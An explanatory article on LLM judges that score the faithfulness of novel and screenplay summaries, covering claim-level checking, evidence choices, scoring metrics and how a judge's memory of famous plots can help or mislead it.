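# LLM judges of story summaries: how remembered plots affect factual scores, and what happens on stories the judge has never seen

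## What a factuality judge does, and what it may already know

A factuality judge is a program that reads a summary and decides whether its statements are true to the text it summarises. It is now usually a large language model (LLM) working from written instructions, called an LLM judge. When the summary is of a novel, film or other story, the model may have already learned the plot during training, a difficulty that does not arise with a private memo.

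A film company might have an unproduced screenplay for a drama series that runs to over 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Nobody has time to read it, so a model has written a one-page summary, and the company would want to know whether the summary is right before investing. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar use, in which media companies read summaries to decide which long narratives to produce, and those summaries often contain errors. A length of 100,000 tokens is more typical of a series or a novel than of a single film. The 2,200 film screenplays in *MovieSum* (Saxena and Keller, 2024) average 29,000 words, or about 40,000 tokens.

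Now suppose the company asks the same judge about a summary of *The Lord of the Rings*. The judge's training data almost certainly included plot summaries, reviews and fan arguments about it. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) describes how online discussions of popular films end up in training data. If the summary claims that Sauron is pursuing Gandalf, the judge could reject that without using the script. For the unproduced series, it has only the script. Yet the output looks the same in both cases, a label and perhaps a sentence of explanation. Jeong and colleagues used *Black Panther*, also a popular film, as the example in their own demonstration.

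### Why counting words does not work

The older way to score a summary by machine was to count the words it shares with a reference summary, usually written by a person. The standard measure is ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed. A summary can score highly on word overlap even if it contradicts the reference. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, illustrate this with the seven-word sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and its negation, which only adds "not". ROUGE-1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts, so this pair scores 14/15, or 93%. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, they found a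 correlation of only 0.18 between ROUGE-2 and human judgments of correctness, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Jeong and colleagues ran a similar test on films, using GPT-4o to change a few words in each sentence of the reference summaries in the MENSA dataset so that every sentence became false. ROUGE-L fell from 100 to 81.6. In the same paper, summaries that GPT-4o-mini wrote in its own words from the MENSA scripts scored 12.7. The false summaries scored about six times as high because they kept the references' phrasing.

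BERTScore, a later measure that compares words by meaning instead of spelling, fell even less under the same treatment, to 92.2. Both scores did change, so *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) slightly overstates the problem when it calls both measures unable to detect factual inconsistencies. However, harmless rewording changes ROUGE scores much more than this treatment did.

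For the unproduced series there is a plainer obstacle. ROUGE needs a reference summary and nobody has written one.

### What an LLM judge does instead

A person who knows the text can settle the matter, but slowly: Jeong and colleagues put it at 132 minutes per summary for novels, against a few minutes for a model. Hence the turn to LLM judges. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, write the judge as a function, which in plain words is:

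(result, explanation, feedback) = judge(type of evaluation, criteria, item, references)

An LLM judge may score one item by itself (pointwise), choose the better of two (pairwise) or rank several (listwise), with or without references. A judge of story summaries usually works pointwise and without a reference summary. It compares a single statement from the summary with the story to assess whether the statement is faithful.

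A factuality judge checks a summary one claim at a time. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to split summaries of novels into claims. Each claim had to be understandable on its own, so names had to replace the pronouns in a claim like "he betrays her". Where possible, it also had to include its time, place and cause. The judge receives each claim with evidence, which is the part of the source text it is shown. This may be a few passages, the whole book or, in some experiments, nothing. The judge then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, and the summary's score is the share of its claims that are supported.

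One of the summaries in Jeong and colleagues' paper can be split into four claims: Frodo carries the Ring, Gandalf warned him that its master is Sauron, Sauron is searching for it, and Sauron is pursuing Gandalf. The last claim is wrong because Sauron is pursuing Frodo, so the correct score is 75%.

Real claims are not always clearly true or false. Kim and colleagues gave human readers four labels: "faithful," "unfaithful," "partial support" and "can't verify." They dropped the last two as too subjective when they tested judges, so their tests leave out the claims readers would be most likely to disagree about.

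### Faithful, and true

A claim in a summary is faithful if the source text supports it, so a claim can be true without being faithful. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) give an example in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. A BBC article about a candidate for mayor of London did not give the year of the election, but one model's summary added "2016", which was correct. Maynez and colleagues call such an addition from outside the source an extrinsic hallucination, and a distortion of something in the source an intrinsic one.

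A story summary can be unfaithful to its source even when it matches another version of the story. For example, Tom Bombadil appears in Tolkien's novel but not in Peter Jackson's films, so a summary of the film script that gives him a scene is unfaithful.

The choice of standard can change which summaries look more accurate. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five current models. On science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when only the source document counted as support, but recovered when outside knowledge counted too. The paper attributes this to human writers more often adding background on purpose, while models more often make things up. An unproduced script has no outside knowledge to check against, so a judge can only assess a summary's faithfulness to the script.

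A story can support a claim in a summary without stating it literally. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) told annotators that a summary must not misrepresent the story's details or add unsupported ones, and that they should ignore commentary on the story's themes. In one story, the narrator says of his Valentine's date, "Her heart was mine," meaning that he intends to cut it out and eat it. The summary described someone who dreams of finding love, and a careful team of annotators accepted that description.

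### What the judge brings with it

Parametric knowledge is what a model retains from training in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as opposed to what it reads in the prompt. Models can retain a lot about famous books. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, asked two models for detailed plot summaries of 25 classics, from *Hamlet* to *Ulysses*, giving them only the title and author. In a second condition, they supplied the full text and told the models not to use prior knowledge of the book, though a model may not be able to follow that instruction.

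A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to its maker, the training data contains little or nothing. This date may not match what the model has learned. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the reported cutoff from an effective cutoff, which is defined separately for each resource, such as Wikipedia. The effective cutoff is the date of the version of that resource that the model matches best. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested many models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to find the date at which their answers got sharply worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, that date was September 2023, but OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024, and the model, when asked, gave September 2021. A novel published in early 2024 therefore falls before the cutoff OpenAI declared but after the other two dates.

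A story's date is only a proxy for whether the judge has any usable memory of it. A story is unfamiliar if the judge has no such memory, and post-cutoff if it first became public after the judge's knowledge cutoff. The two groups only partly overlap. A new film of *Pride and Prejudice* is post-cutoff but familiar. Stories written before the cutoff can also be unfamiliar. Subbiah and colleagues picked little-read stories from Reddit because the training data was unlikely to contain summaries of them, and an unpublished script from 1990 is even less likely to be familiar. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated story worlds, tests the models' memory directly. It keeps a story only if none of five memory tests, run on each of six models, finds evidence that the model remembers the text.

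### Scoring the judge

Testing a judge requires comparing its labels for a set of claims with labels people assigned by hand. Accuracy, the share of labels the judge gets right, is misleading when few claims are unfaithful. Kim and colleagues tested their judges on 723 claims, of which human readers had marked 69 unfaithful. A judge that labeled every claim "faithful" would get 90% right without catching any of the unfaithful ones.

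Researchers therefore look at the unfaithful claims separately. Suppose a summary has 20 claims, 4 of them unfaithful, and the judge flags 5, of which 3 are unfaithful. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 3 out of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims caught, 3 out of 4, or 75%. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 67%, and it stays low if either one is low. The judge's accuracy over all 20 claims is 85%, but a judge that flags nothing would get 80%. Subbiah and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unfaithful claims judged correctly and the share of faithful claims judged correctly. This judge gets 81%, and the one that flags nothing gets 50%.

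Other studies test whether the judge ranks whole summaries as people do. Suppose human readers rank four summaries A, B, C, D, and the judge ranks them B, A, C, D. Spearman's correlation, which is based on the differences in rank, is 0.8. Kendall's correlation is based on pairs of summaries. The judge orders five of the six possible pairs as the readers do and one the other way, so Kendall's correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Both correlations range from −1 to 1.

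Neither number measures whether the scores are too high overall, so a judge that gives every summary between 96% and 99% can have a perfect rank correlation while missing most errors. A "strong" correlation can also leave a lot of disagreement. Jeong and colleagues, following a common convention, call a Kendall correlation strong from 0.30 upwards. If there are no ties, 0.30 means that the judge and readers order only 65% of pairs the same way.

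Pair accuracy comes from *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024). Readers of recent novels wrote minimal pairs, each made up of a true and a false claim about the same event or character that differ only in the false detail. For example, "Sauron is pursuing Frodo" and "Sauron is pursuing Gandalf" would form a pair. The judge sees each claim separately and earns credit only if it labels both correctly. A judge that labels both claims correctly in two of four pairs, and one claim correctly in each of the other two, gets 75% of the claims right but has a pair accuracy of 50%. Random guessing gives 25%. A judge that labels every claim true gets zero, so a result below 25% may simply reflect a tendency to favour one answer.

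Mistakes in the human labels affect all of these measures. Subbiah and colleagues had different groups label the same 96 summaries. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk called 97% of them faithful, freelancers hired through Upwork 64%, and the researchers 45%. A judge that called every summary faithful would therefore agree with 97% of the Mechanical Turk labels but only 45% of the researchers' labels. It also helps if the labeller cannot see the judge's answer first. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of faithfulness labels, an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the models' predictions.

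### Help or hindrance

*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, treats parametric memory as either a resource or a contamination risk, depending on the researcher's goal. For a factuality judge, it could be both.

One question is whether memory helps the judge on stories it knows, so that it does worse on new ones. Jeong and colleagues write that LLM-based measures tend to be less reliable on narratives outside the training data, but they offer this as the reason for an experiment and do not measure it. Li and colleagues make a similar point about judging without references in general, writing that results are hard to get right when the model lacks relevant knowledge. This is plausible for stories but not obvious, because the script itself is supposed to supply the knowledge, and a judge that read well enough would not need memory.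 If memory does help, accuracy measured on famous novels overstates how accurate the judge will be on the film company's scripts, and the size of the difference matters.

Memory may also mislead the judge. *Task Matters* (2025), a study of what models do when a text contradicts what they remember, warns that parametric knowledge may systematically bias LLM judges. Suppose the company's next script adapts a well-known novel and spares a character who dies in the book. The summary correctly reports that she lives. A judge that relies on its memory of the novel will mark this claim false, and it would accept a summary that wrongly said she dies. A test set of famous stories in their usual versions would never reveal this fault, because the remembered plot and the text agree.

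## Choosing what the judge is shown: nothing, passages or the whole book

How much a judge relies on memory depends partly on the evidence it is shown. If it sees none of the story, or the wrong passage, it can only guess or use what it learned in training. Supplying the whole book ensures that the right passage is included, but the judge may miss it, because a novel can run to 120,000 tokens and the detail that settles a claim may take up one line.

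### From summary to score

Checking a summary claim by claim takes four steps: split the summary into claims, find evidence for each, ask for a verdict on each and average the verdicts. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used these steps to check model-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. They split the biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A model's FActScore is the average share of supported facts in its texts, excluding refusals. Human annotators gave ChatGPT a score of 58%. In the automated version, a program retrieves passages and a language model gives the verdicts. Its estimates of a model's overall score had an error of less than 2%, but missed errors and false alarms can cancel out in that score.

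Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, designed a cheaper version for long documents. It works on whole sentences and does not prompt a judge. A program turns every sentence of the summary and the source into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each summary sentence it picks the three source sentences with the most similar vectors and adds the sentence before and after each one. An older measure called BARTScore then rates how probable the summary sentence is, given each of these snippets. The best of the three ratings counts, and the summary's score is the average over its J sentences:

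(1/J) × Σ (best rating of sentence j against its three snippets)

On two sets of scientific papers, this score had a Kendall correlation of 0.61 with expert ratings, against 0.39 and 0.49 for BARTScore alone. However, the experts had seen only two snippets for each sentence, which a program had also picked by vector similarity. If the search missed the deciding passage, the experts probably missed it too. On a third set, whose annotators had considered the whole article, the correlation was 0.29.

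### Where the steps go wrong on a story

FActScore rests on three assumptions: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict or repeat itself. Wikipedia biographies come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but a novel can break all three. In Rebecca Ross's fantasy novel *Divine Rivals*, Roman is engaged to Elinor early on and later marries Iris, so whether the text supports "Roman is engaged to Elinor" depends on which chapter the judge sees.

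A search can miss relevant passages when they refer to a character differently from the claim being checked. Iris exchanges letters with someone called Carver, who turns out to be Roman, so a search for Roman's letters may miss the ones signed "Carver". Pronouns are a more common problem. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 put names into every claim, but the novel may use only "he" and "she" for pages at a time. A search that matches words can therefore miss the right paragraph, and a judge given that paragraph may not be able to tell who "he" is. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, help the judge identify who is meant by giving it the full passage around any sentence they select from the source.

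Some claims have no deciding passage. A summary of *Yellowface* claimed that Patricia Liu confronts June over a stolen manuscript, and a reader rejected the claim because Patricia never does. No page of the book contains that information. Claims about theme or structure have the opposite problem, too much evidence. When asked for supporting quotations, one of Kim and colleagues' readers wrote, "I could recite the entire book."

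Keeping only the best-matching passage, as LongDocFACTScore does, leaves a claim that joins facts from chapters 2 and 30 without full support. The chance of a false match also grows with the number of passages. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a false claim on 2% of passages, and these mistakes are independent. The claim then has a 6% chance of being accepted with three passages, and a 70% chance with 60, enough to cover a novel.

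A judge that sees one claim at a time will usually miss omissions and problems with the order of events, even if all its verdicts are correct. A summary that leaves out the ending can therefore score 100%. Kim and colleagues' readers complained about the order of events in 33% to 62% of summaries, depending on the model that wrote them, and about omissions in 52% to 85%.

### The FABLES experiment

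*FABLES* still has the fullest test of these choices on novels. Kim and colleagues hired 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure, and bought electronic copies of 26 of those books, averaging 121,000 tokens. They aimed for books from 2023 and 2024, which models were less likely to have seen, but their list dates two of the books to 2022 and 2020, and one is nonfiction. They do not give the judges' knowledge cutoffs, so the dates alone do not show that the judges had not seen the stories.

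Five models each summarised every book in chunks and then merged the chunk summaries. The readers labelled 3,158 claims from the merged summaries and quoted passages to justify their labels. This took about 11 hours per book and cost $5,200 in total. They marked 91% of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries as faithful, compared with 69% of those in Mixtral's. For two books, a second reader labelled the same 115 claims as the first and agreed on 91% of them. Since most claims are faithful, two readers would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement.

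Kim and colleagues then tested LLM judges on seven of the shorter books, with 654 faithful and 69 unfaithful claims. The prompt contained some evidence and one claim, and asked whether the claim was true or false. They compared four kinds of evidence:

- nothing
- the quotations that the human readers had picked
- the five passages, of up to 256 tokens each, that best matched the claim in a keyword search called BM25
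- the whole book

The last two rows of the table are calculated from the claim counts, for comparison.

| Evidence | Judge | F1, faithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.305 | 0.167 |
| Readers' quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.675 | 0.259 |
| Retrieved passages | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.779 | 0.249 |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.932 | 0.386 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.955 | 0.582 |
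| None needed | Always answers "faithful" | 0.950 | 0 |
| None needed | Always answers "unfaithful" | 0 | 0.174 |

Without any text from the books, GPT-4 Turbo rejected most claims, including most of the true ones, and did slightly worse on unfaithful claims than a judge that rejects everything. It did not remember enough of these books to judge the claims. One possible sign of memory in the results for all 26 books is that, without any text, the judge accepted half of the true claims about *The Wager*, a history of a real shipwreck, but less than a quarter for most of the other books. This could reflect knowledge of the shipwreck, but the rate was just as high for *Weyward*, a novel published in 2023.

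The readers' quotations helped less than one might expect because they were often too short for a judge that had not read the book, though a short passage can be enough for someone who knows the story. Across all 26 books, the quotations averaged 244 tokens for claims GPT-4 Turbo accepted and 149 for claims it rejected, which suggests that it rejected some claims for lack of context.

Showing the judge the whole book worked best, but judging the 723 claims this way cost about $720 with GPT-4 Turbo ($1.00 per claim) and $1,070 with Claude 3 Opus ($1.48 per claim). The human labels cost $1.65 per claim.

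### Base rates

The table also shows why the F1 score for faithful claims is nearly useless here. The judge that always answers "faithful" is right 90.5% of the time, which is also its precision on faithful claims. Its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 654 / (654 + 723), or 0.950, close to the best real judge's 0.955. On unfaithful claims, the same two judges had F1 scores of 0 and 0.582.

In Kim and colleagues' counts, Claude 3 Opus flagged 72 claims as unfaithful, was right about 41 and missed another 28, for an accuracy of 91.8%. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 76 and was right about 28, for an accuracy of 87.7%. A judge that flagged nothing would be more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo, although it would miss every unfaithful claim and GPT-4 Turbo found 41% of them.

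An average score can look more accurate than the individual verdicts behind it. The readers found 90.5% of the claims faithful and Claude 3 Opus accepted 90.0%, because the 31 faithful claims it rejected roughly balanced the 28 unfaithful ones it accepted. The average can still mislead when comparing summarisers. The readers judged 93% of the claims from GPT-4's summaries faithful and 86% of those from GPT-4 Turbo's, while Claude 3 Opus accepted 88% and 90%, reversing the order. A company that used this judge to choose between them would have picked the one the readers found less faithful, though with only seven books the reversal may be partly luck.

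GPT-4 Turbo also caught a smaller share of the unfaithful claims in its own summaries (3 of 17) than in summaries by other models (25 of 52). Claude 3 Opus caught 9 of the same 17, so those claims were not especially hard to find. The samples are small, but the results are a reason to use different models for writing and judging.

Better summaries make the judge's job harder. As a judge, Claude 3 Opus caught 59% of unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 4.7% of faithful ones. If only 2% of claims were unfaithful, about the share in Claude 3 Opus's own summaries, a judge with the same rates would find 12 of the 20 errors in 1,000 claims and raise 46 false alarms, so only about one flag in five would be correct. These rates may also change as summaries improve. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, found that advanced checking systems can catch more of the errors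 in older summaries but still struggle with false alarms and fine-grained errors.

### Why the errors are hard to refute

Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by the reasoning needed to reject them. For 37%, the book directly contradicts the claim. For example, one summary places a gathering at Victor's house, but the book says it is at Helen's. Another 50% need indirect reasoning, either combining several parts of the book or showing that nothing in it supports the claim. The rest depend on a subjective judgment or on information from outside the book.

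One indirect case is the claim that Alex and Jack bond over their shared experiences. No sentence in the novel contradicts it, so to reject it the reader had to know that Jack comes from a wealthy home, gather the few details the book gives about Alex's life, and see that the two have nothing in common.

Such errors are common because summaries state much that a novel leaves implicit. The largest group of unfaithful claims, 39%, concerned the state of a character or a relationship, and another 11% concerned causes and motives. A novel may show two people together in a dozen scenes without ever describing how they feel about each other. A summariser has to describe those feelings, and a wrong description will usually sound plausible.

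Of the 28 unfaithful claims that Claude 3 Opus missed, 75% required indirect reasoning, compared with 63% of all the unfaithful claims in the seven books. This fits the explanation, but the difference amounts to only three or four claims. GPT-4 Turbo also missed at least 24 of the 28, which is more useful to know when deciding whether to add a second judge.

### Passages against whole texts in later studies

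Metropolitansky and Larson repeated part of the experiment with newer models and got the opposite ranking. They made new summaries of 22 of the FABLES books and labelled 734 claims, of which 14% were not fully supported. GPT-4o with retrieved passages found 70% of these. Of the two models given the whole book, Gemini 1.5 Pro found 31% and GPT-4.1 Mini found 18%.

This comparison does not establish that passages beat whole books, because no model in it worked both ways and the gap could come from differences between the models. The amount of retrieved text also differed. Kim and colleagues gave their judge at most 1,280 tokens per claim, while GPT-4o received 15 chunks of up to 2,048 tokens each, or as much as a quarter of an average book. Metropolitansky and Larson also chose that number of chunks because it gave the best results on the same claims. The results suggest that a few short passages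 are too little and that some models handle a whole novel badly.

Their own method replaces the similarity search with a model that reads the text 40 sentences at a time and picks out those relevant to the claim. A second call then gives the verdict. The method traces claims back to the book through the partial summaries that the summariser produced along the way, so it only works if those were kept. In its more cautious setting, it found about as many unsupported claims as GPT-4o with retrieved passages (71%), but 76% of its flags were correct, compared with 40%. It cost $1.20 per claim in this setting, ten times as much as retrieval. In a test on six of the books, the reading step mattered most, and balanced accuracy fell from 80.5% to 75.4% at best when they replaced it with similarity search.

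The scores above come from models of 2024 and early 2025. Current models are much stronger at long tasks, so they may well do better, but there appears to be no published FABLES result for a 2026 model.

The choice matters less on shorter documents. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge summaries from eight datasets, once with the full text and once with each part separately. Balanced accuracy was 64.1% with the full text and 63.3% with the best verdict from any part. Averaging the verdicts across parts gave 59.9%, as one would expect when only one part supports a true claim. The texts averaged under 8,000 words, and the comparison excludes stories because the one story dataset was not divided into parts.

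The order of the text also affected the judge. Moving the most relevant documents to the beginning, middle or end changed balanced accuracy by up to 7.8 points, even in a collection of news articles that was originally in random order. For a novel, whose chapters have to stay in order, this implies that a judge may check a claim about chapter 20 less reliably than one about chapter 1.

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) examined how six automatic measures of the kind that LongDocFACTScore extends handle evidence spread across a document. The tests used legal texts, scientific texts and science fiction stories. The measures became less reliable on claims that resembled many parts of the source. In *Divine Rivals*, "Iris is looking for her brother" would be such a claim, since much of the book touches on it and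 there would be little basis for ranking one passage above another in a search.

Adding neighbouring sentences to the evidence helped somewhat. One measure, MiniCheck, gave expert-written summaries of the stories an average score of 0.11 out of 1 when its evidence was single sentences, and 0.19 when the evidence also included two sentences on either side. Experts presumably got most of the story right, so both scores look far too low. But Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels for these summaries, and their study measures how steady the scores are, not how accurate. The scores were not very steady, shifting when GPT-4o reworded a summary without changing its facts.

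Long inputs remain a problem in 2026, at least when a judge has to find errors without being told where to look. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, asked an LLM judge to list the contradictions inside machine-written stories. The judge reported about 40% fewer contradictions per 10,000 words in 50,000-word stories than in 20,000-word ones, and about 40% fewer again in 100,000-word stories. A story five times as long produced only about 1.8 times as many reports. Wan and Chen attribute this to the judge missing contradictions, though they could not measure its recall directly because they did not know how many errors each story contained. To address the problem, they had the judge read everything but report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words.

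Checking a summary one claim at a time narrows the task in a similar way, because the judge has a specific claim to look for. However, it must read the book again for every claim, so checking a summary with 20 claims against a novel of 120,000 tokens requires reading 2.4 million tokens.

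## How a remembered plot changes a verdict

When the evidence does not settle a claim, a judge that knows the story can still give the right verdict from memory. A judge with no memory of the story relies in such cases on common sense and genre convention. In a fantasy, for example, it might expect the villain to pursue whoever has the magic object. But a judge that knows the story can also trust its memory over the evidence when the text departs from the version it knows, as when an adaptation spares a character who dies in the novel.

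### When the evidence is insufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models answer correctly without enough evidence. The researchers took questions from three public collections and had Gemini 1.5 Pro decide whether the accompanying text contained enough information for a definitive answer. When the text did not, the strongest models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time.

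Memory explains only part of this. A guess at a yes/no question is right half the time, and a judge that labels claims true or false is always answering such a question. In other cases the model had to combine partial evidence with a remembered fact. One question, for example, asked which role a film's star had played in a sitcom, but the text listed only the film's actresses, not their roles. Many correct answers remained even after Joren and colleagues left out the questions that models could answer without any text. Some were presumably lucky guesses, but a model may also remember enough to fill in a partial passage without remembering enough to answer unaided. For a similar reason, Karpinska and colleagues warn that a model may benefit from having seen a story in training even if it fails a closed-book test, in which it answers without the story.

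Models also seldom decline to answer when the evidence is missing. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined all questions when it had no text, but only 18.6% when it had some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% without text and 52% with some. Part of the drop is appropriate, since the text often contained the answer, but all the models often gave wrong answers when it did not. The judges in the FABLES experiment had to choose between true and false, so they could not decline.

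Without seeing the text, GPT-4 correctly answered 60.9% of the multiple-choice questions about well-known novels in *NovelQA* (2024), and Claude 2.1 got 51.8% right. When they had to write their own answers, which leaves little room for lucky guesses, they scored 34.3% and 22.4%. By contrast, GPT-4 Turbo rejected most true claims about the recent novels in FABLES without the text.

*Speak, Memory* (2023) found that how well ChatGPT and GPT-4 have memorised a book depends on how popular it is on the web. Memorisation also varies by model. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) measured how much of existing works three models reproduced. All three reproduced the whole plot of "The Tortoise and the Hare", and none reproduced the plots of the Urdu classics. For "The Monkey's Paw", the GPT model scored 0.90 out of 1 on theme but only 0.29 on plot. A judge with that kind of memory could recognise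 a story's theme but get its plot wrong.

### How much accuracy memory could add

A simple formula shows when this matters. It is only an illustration, with invented values, and does not come from a published study:

accuracy = e·a + (1 − e) × [m·r + (1 − m)·g]

- e is the chance that the evidence is sufficient
- a is the judge's accuracy when it is
- m is the chance that the judge remembers the relevant part of the plot
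- r is its accuracy when it relies on that memory
- g is its accuracy when it has to guess

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the evidence is sufficient (a = 0.9). When the evidence is insufficient, the judge is right 95% of the time if it remembers the relevant part of the plot (r = 0.95) and 50% of the time if it doesn't (g = 0.5). If the evidence is sufficient for 70% of claims and the judge remembers the relevant part of the plot 60% of the time (m = 0.6), its accuracy is 86.1%. On an unfamiliar story, m is zero and accuracy falls to 78.0%. If the evidence is sufficient for 95% of claims, accuracy falls by only 1.35 points, from 89.35% to 88.0%.

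The loss is (1 − e) × m × (r − g), so it is proportional to the share of claims with insufficient evidence. A film company that moves from famous films to its own scripts would lose little if the judge nearly always had the right scene, and much more if it often did not. If the judge has the full script but overlooks the deciding line, the effect on the loss is much the same as if it had never received that line.

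An r of 0.95 may be reasonable for the main events of a famous plot, but models remember facts in general less reliably. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, had models rate claims about the real world from memory alone. They report ROC-AUC, the chance that a model rates a random true claim as more likely true than a random false one. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-4.1 averaged 84% across nine datasets, and three small models averaged 69% to 75%. A small judge therefore probably gains less from memory on famous stories and would lose less on new ones.

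### When the text departs from the remembered version

A model may remember a different version of a story from the one in the prompt. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), researchers got a model to reproduce much of the first Harry Potter book and compared the result with a digital copy. In one line of chapter one, the model has Hagrid taking a motorbike back to Sirius, while the copy has him only taking it away. The model's wording comes from editions printed before 2004, and later editions changed it to fit the plot of the later books. The claim that Hagrid is returning the bike to Sirius is faithful to the earlier editions but not to the later ones.

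An adaptation can depart from the remembered plot in many more places and usually still contains much of the old version. For example, if the murderer is the butler in a novel but the doctor in the script, the butler will still appear throughout the script. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) found that models more often kept a wrong remembered answer when that answer also appeared in the text. The increase was 4 to 11 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and as little as 1 point for a Mistral model.

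The formula above omits this error. Including it means subtracting the accuracy lost on claims where the evidence is sufficient but the judge follows a different version it has memorized. Suppose the evidence is sufficient for 95% of claims, a tenth of the claims concern events that the adaptation changed, and the judge has memorized the original version of 60% of those events. If it follows its memory half the time, it loses about 2.6 points of accuracy. That is nearly twice the 1.35 points it gained from filling gaps, so its accuracy on that script would be higher if it had not memorized the novel.

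### Judges that reject the reference answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested directly whether judges follow their memory instead of the text. They used four sets of questions: NQ-Open (general knowledge), SciQ (science), PopQA (mostly about people) and FreshQA (facts that may change). The judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. Lee and colleagues then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. The judge still had to go by the reference, so it should have accepted a candidate that matched the wrong answer.

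One question is about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The swapped reference answer is Bing Russell, an actor, instead of Shere Khan, and the candidate answer is also Bing Russell. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, wrote that the reference was wrong and marked the candidate incorrect.

Each question produces four tests, because the judge sees each candidate with each reference. A judge that always gives the same verdict therefore scores 50%. Lee and colleagues swapped the references in two ways. In a random swap, the new reference is an answer of the same type from another question (a person for a person, a number for a number). In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for a question about what makes up Iceland.

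With random swaps, all 13 judges lost accuracy on all four question sets. The largest drop was 59.8 points, for Llama-3.3-70B on SciQ. GPT-4o lost 27.1 to 48.7 points across the question sets, while GPT-5 lost at most 2.8. Plausible swaps lowered accuracy less, by 8.4 to 22.0 points for GPT-4o and at most 1.3 for GPT-5. They are probably the better guide to adaptations, since a screenwriter who changes the murderer will choose another character rather than a random name.

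Most judges had their largest drops on SciQ. Lee and colleagues attribute this to scientific facts being stable and well known to models. The next table shows results for four of the judges on SciQ with random swaps. Its last two columns split the accuracy with swapped references into its two parts.

| Judge | Accuracy, original references | Accuracy, swapped references | Accepted candidates that matched the swapped reference | Rejected candidates that gave the original answer |
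|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B (thinking) | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

The judges failed in different ways, which would matter when checking summaries of an adaptation. GPT-4o rejected most candidates of both kinds. A story judge that behaved like this would wrongly flag correct claims, but it would still catch a summary that mistakenly gave the novel's version. The small Qwen model accepted most candidates of both kinds, so it would miss that mistake. Llama-3.3-70B mostly went by the real answer, so it would both flag correct claims and miss summaries that gave the novel's version.

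Two further tests suggest that memory is the cause. Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions and used its wrong answers as the swapped references. The drop nearly disappeared, so the judges could follow a wrong reference when it matched their own answer. In the second test, the drop was larger when the swapped reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one.

### What changes when memory is weak

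FreshQA labels each question by whether its answer never changes, changes slowly or changes fast. The judges followed swapped references more reliably on fast-changing facts than on long-standing ones, and this is the result that matters most for an unproduced script. Lee and colleagues suggest that models have weaker memories of facts that keep changing, and so follow the reference more readily. The comparison rests on only about 450 questions, which may differ in other ways too, but it fits the results for famous and obscure people.

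On an unfamiliar story, the judge can't rely on memory when the evidence is insufficient, but it also has no remembered plot that could lead it to reject what is in the script. Which effect is larger depends on what the company compares the new script with. The new script can only be harder to judge than a famous film in its usual version, because the remembered plot matches the film. It could be easier to judge than a loose adaptation of a famous novel, because the remembered plot may conflict with the adaptation.

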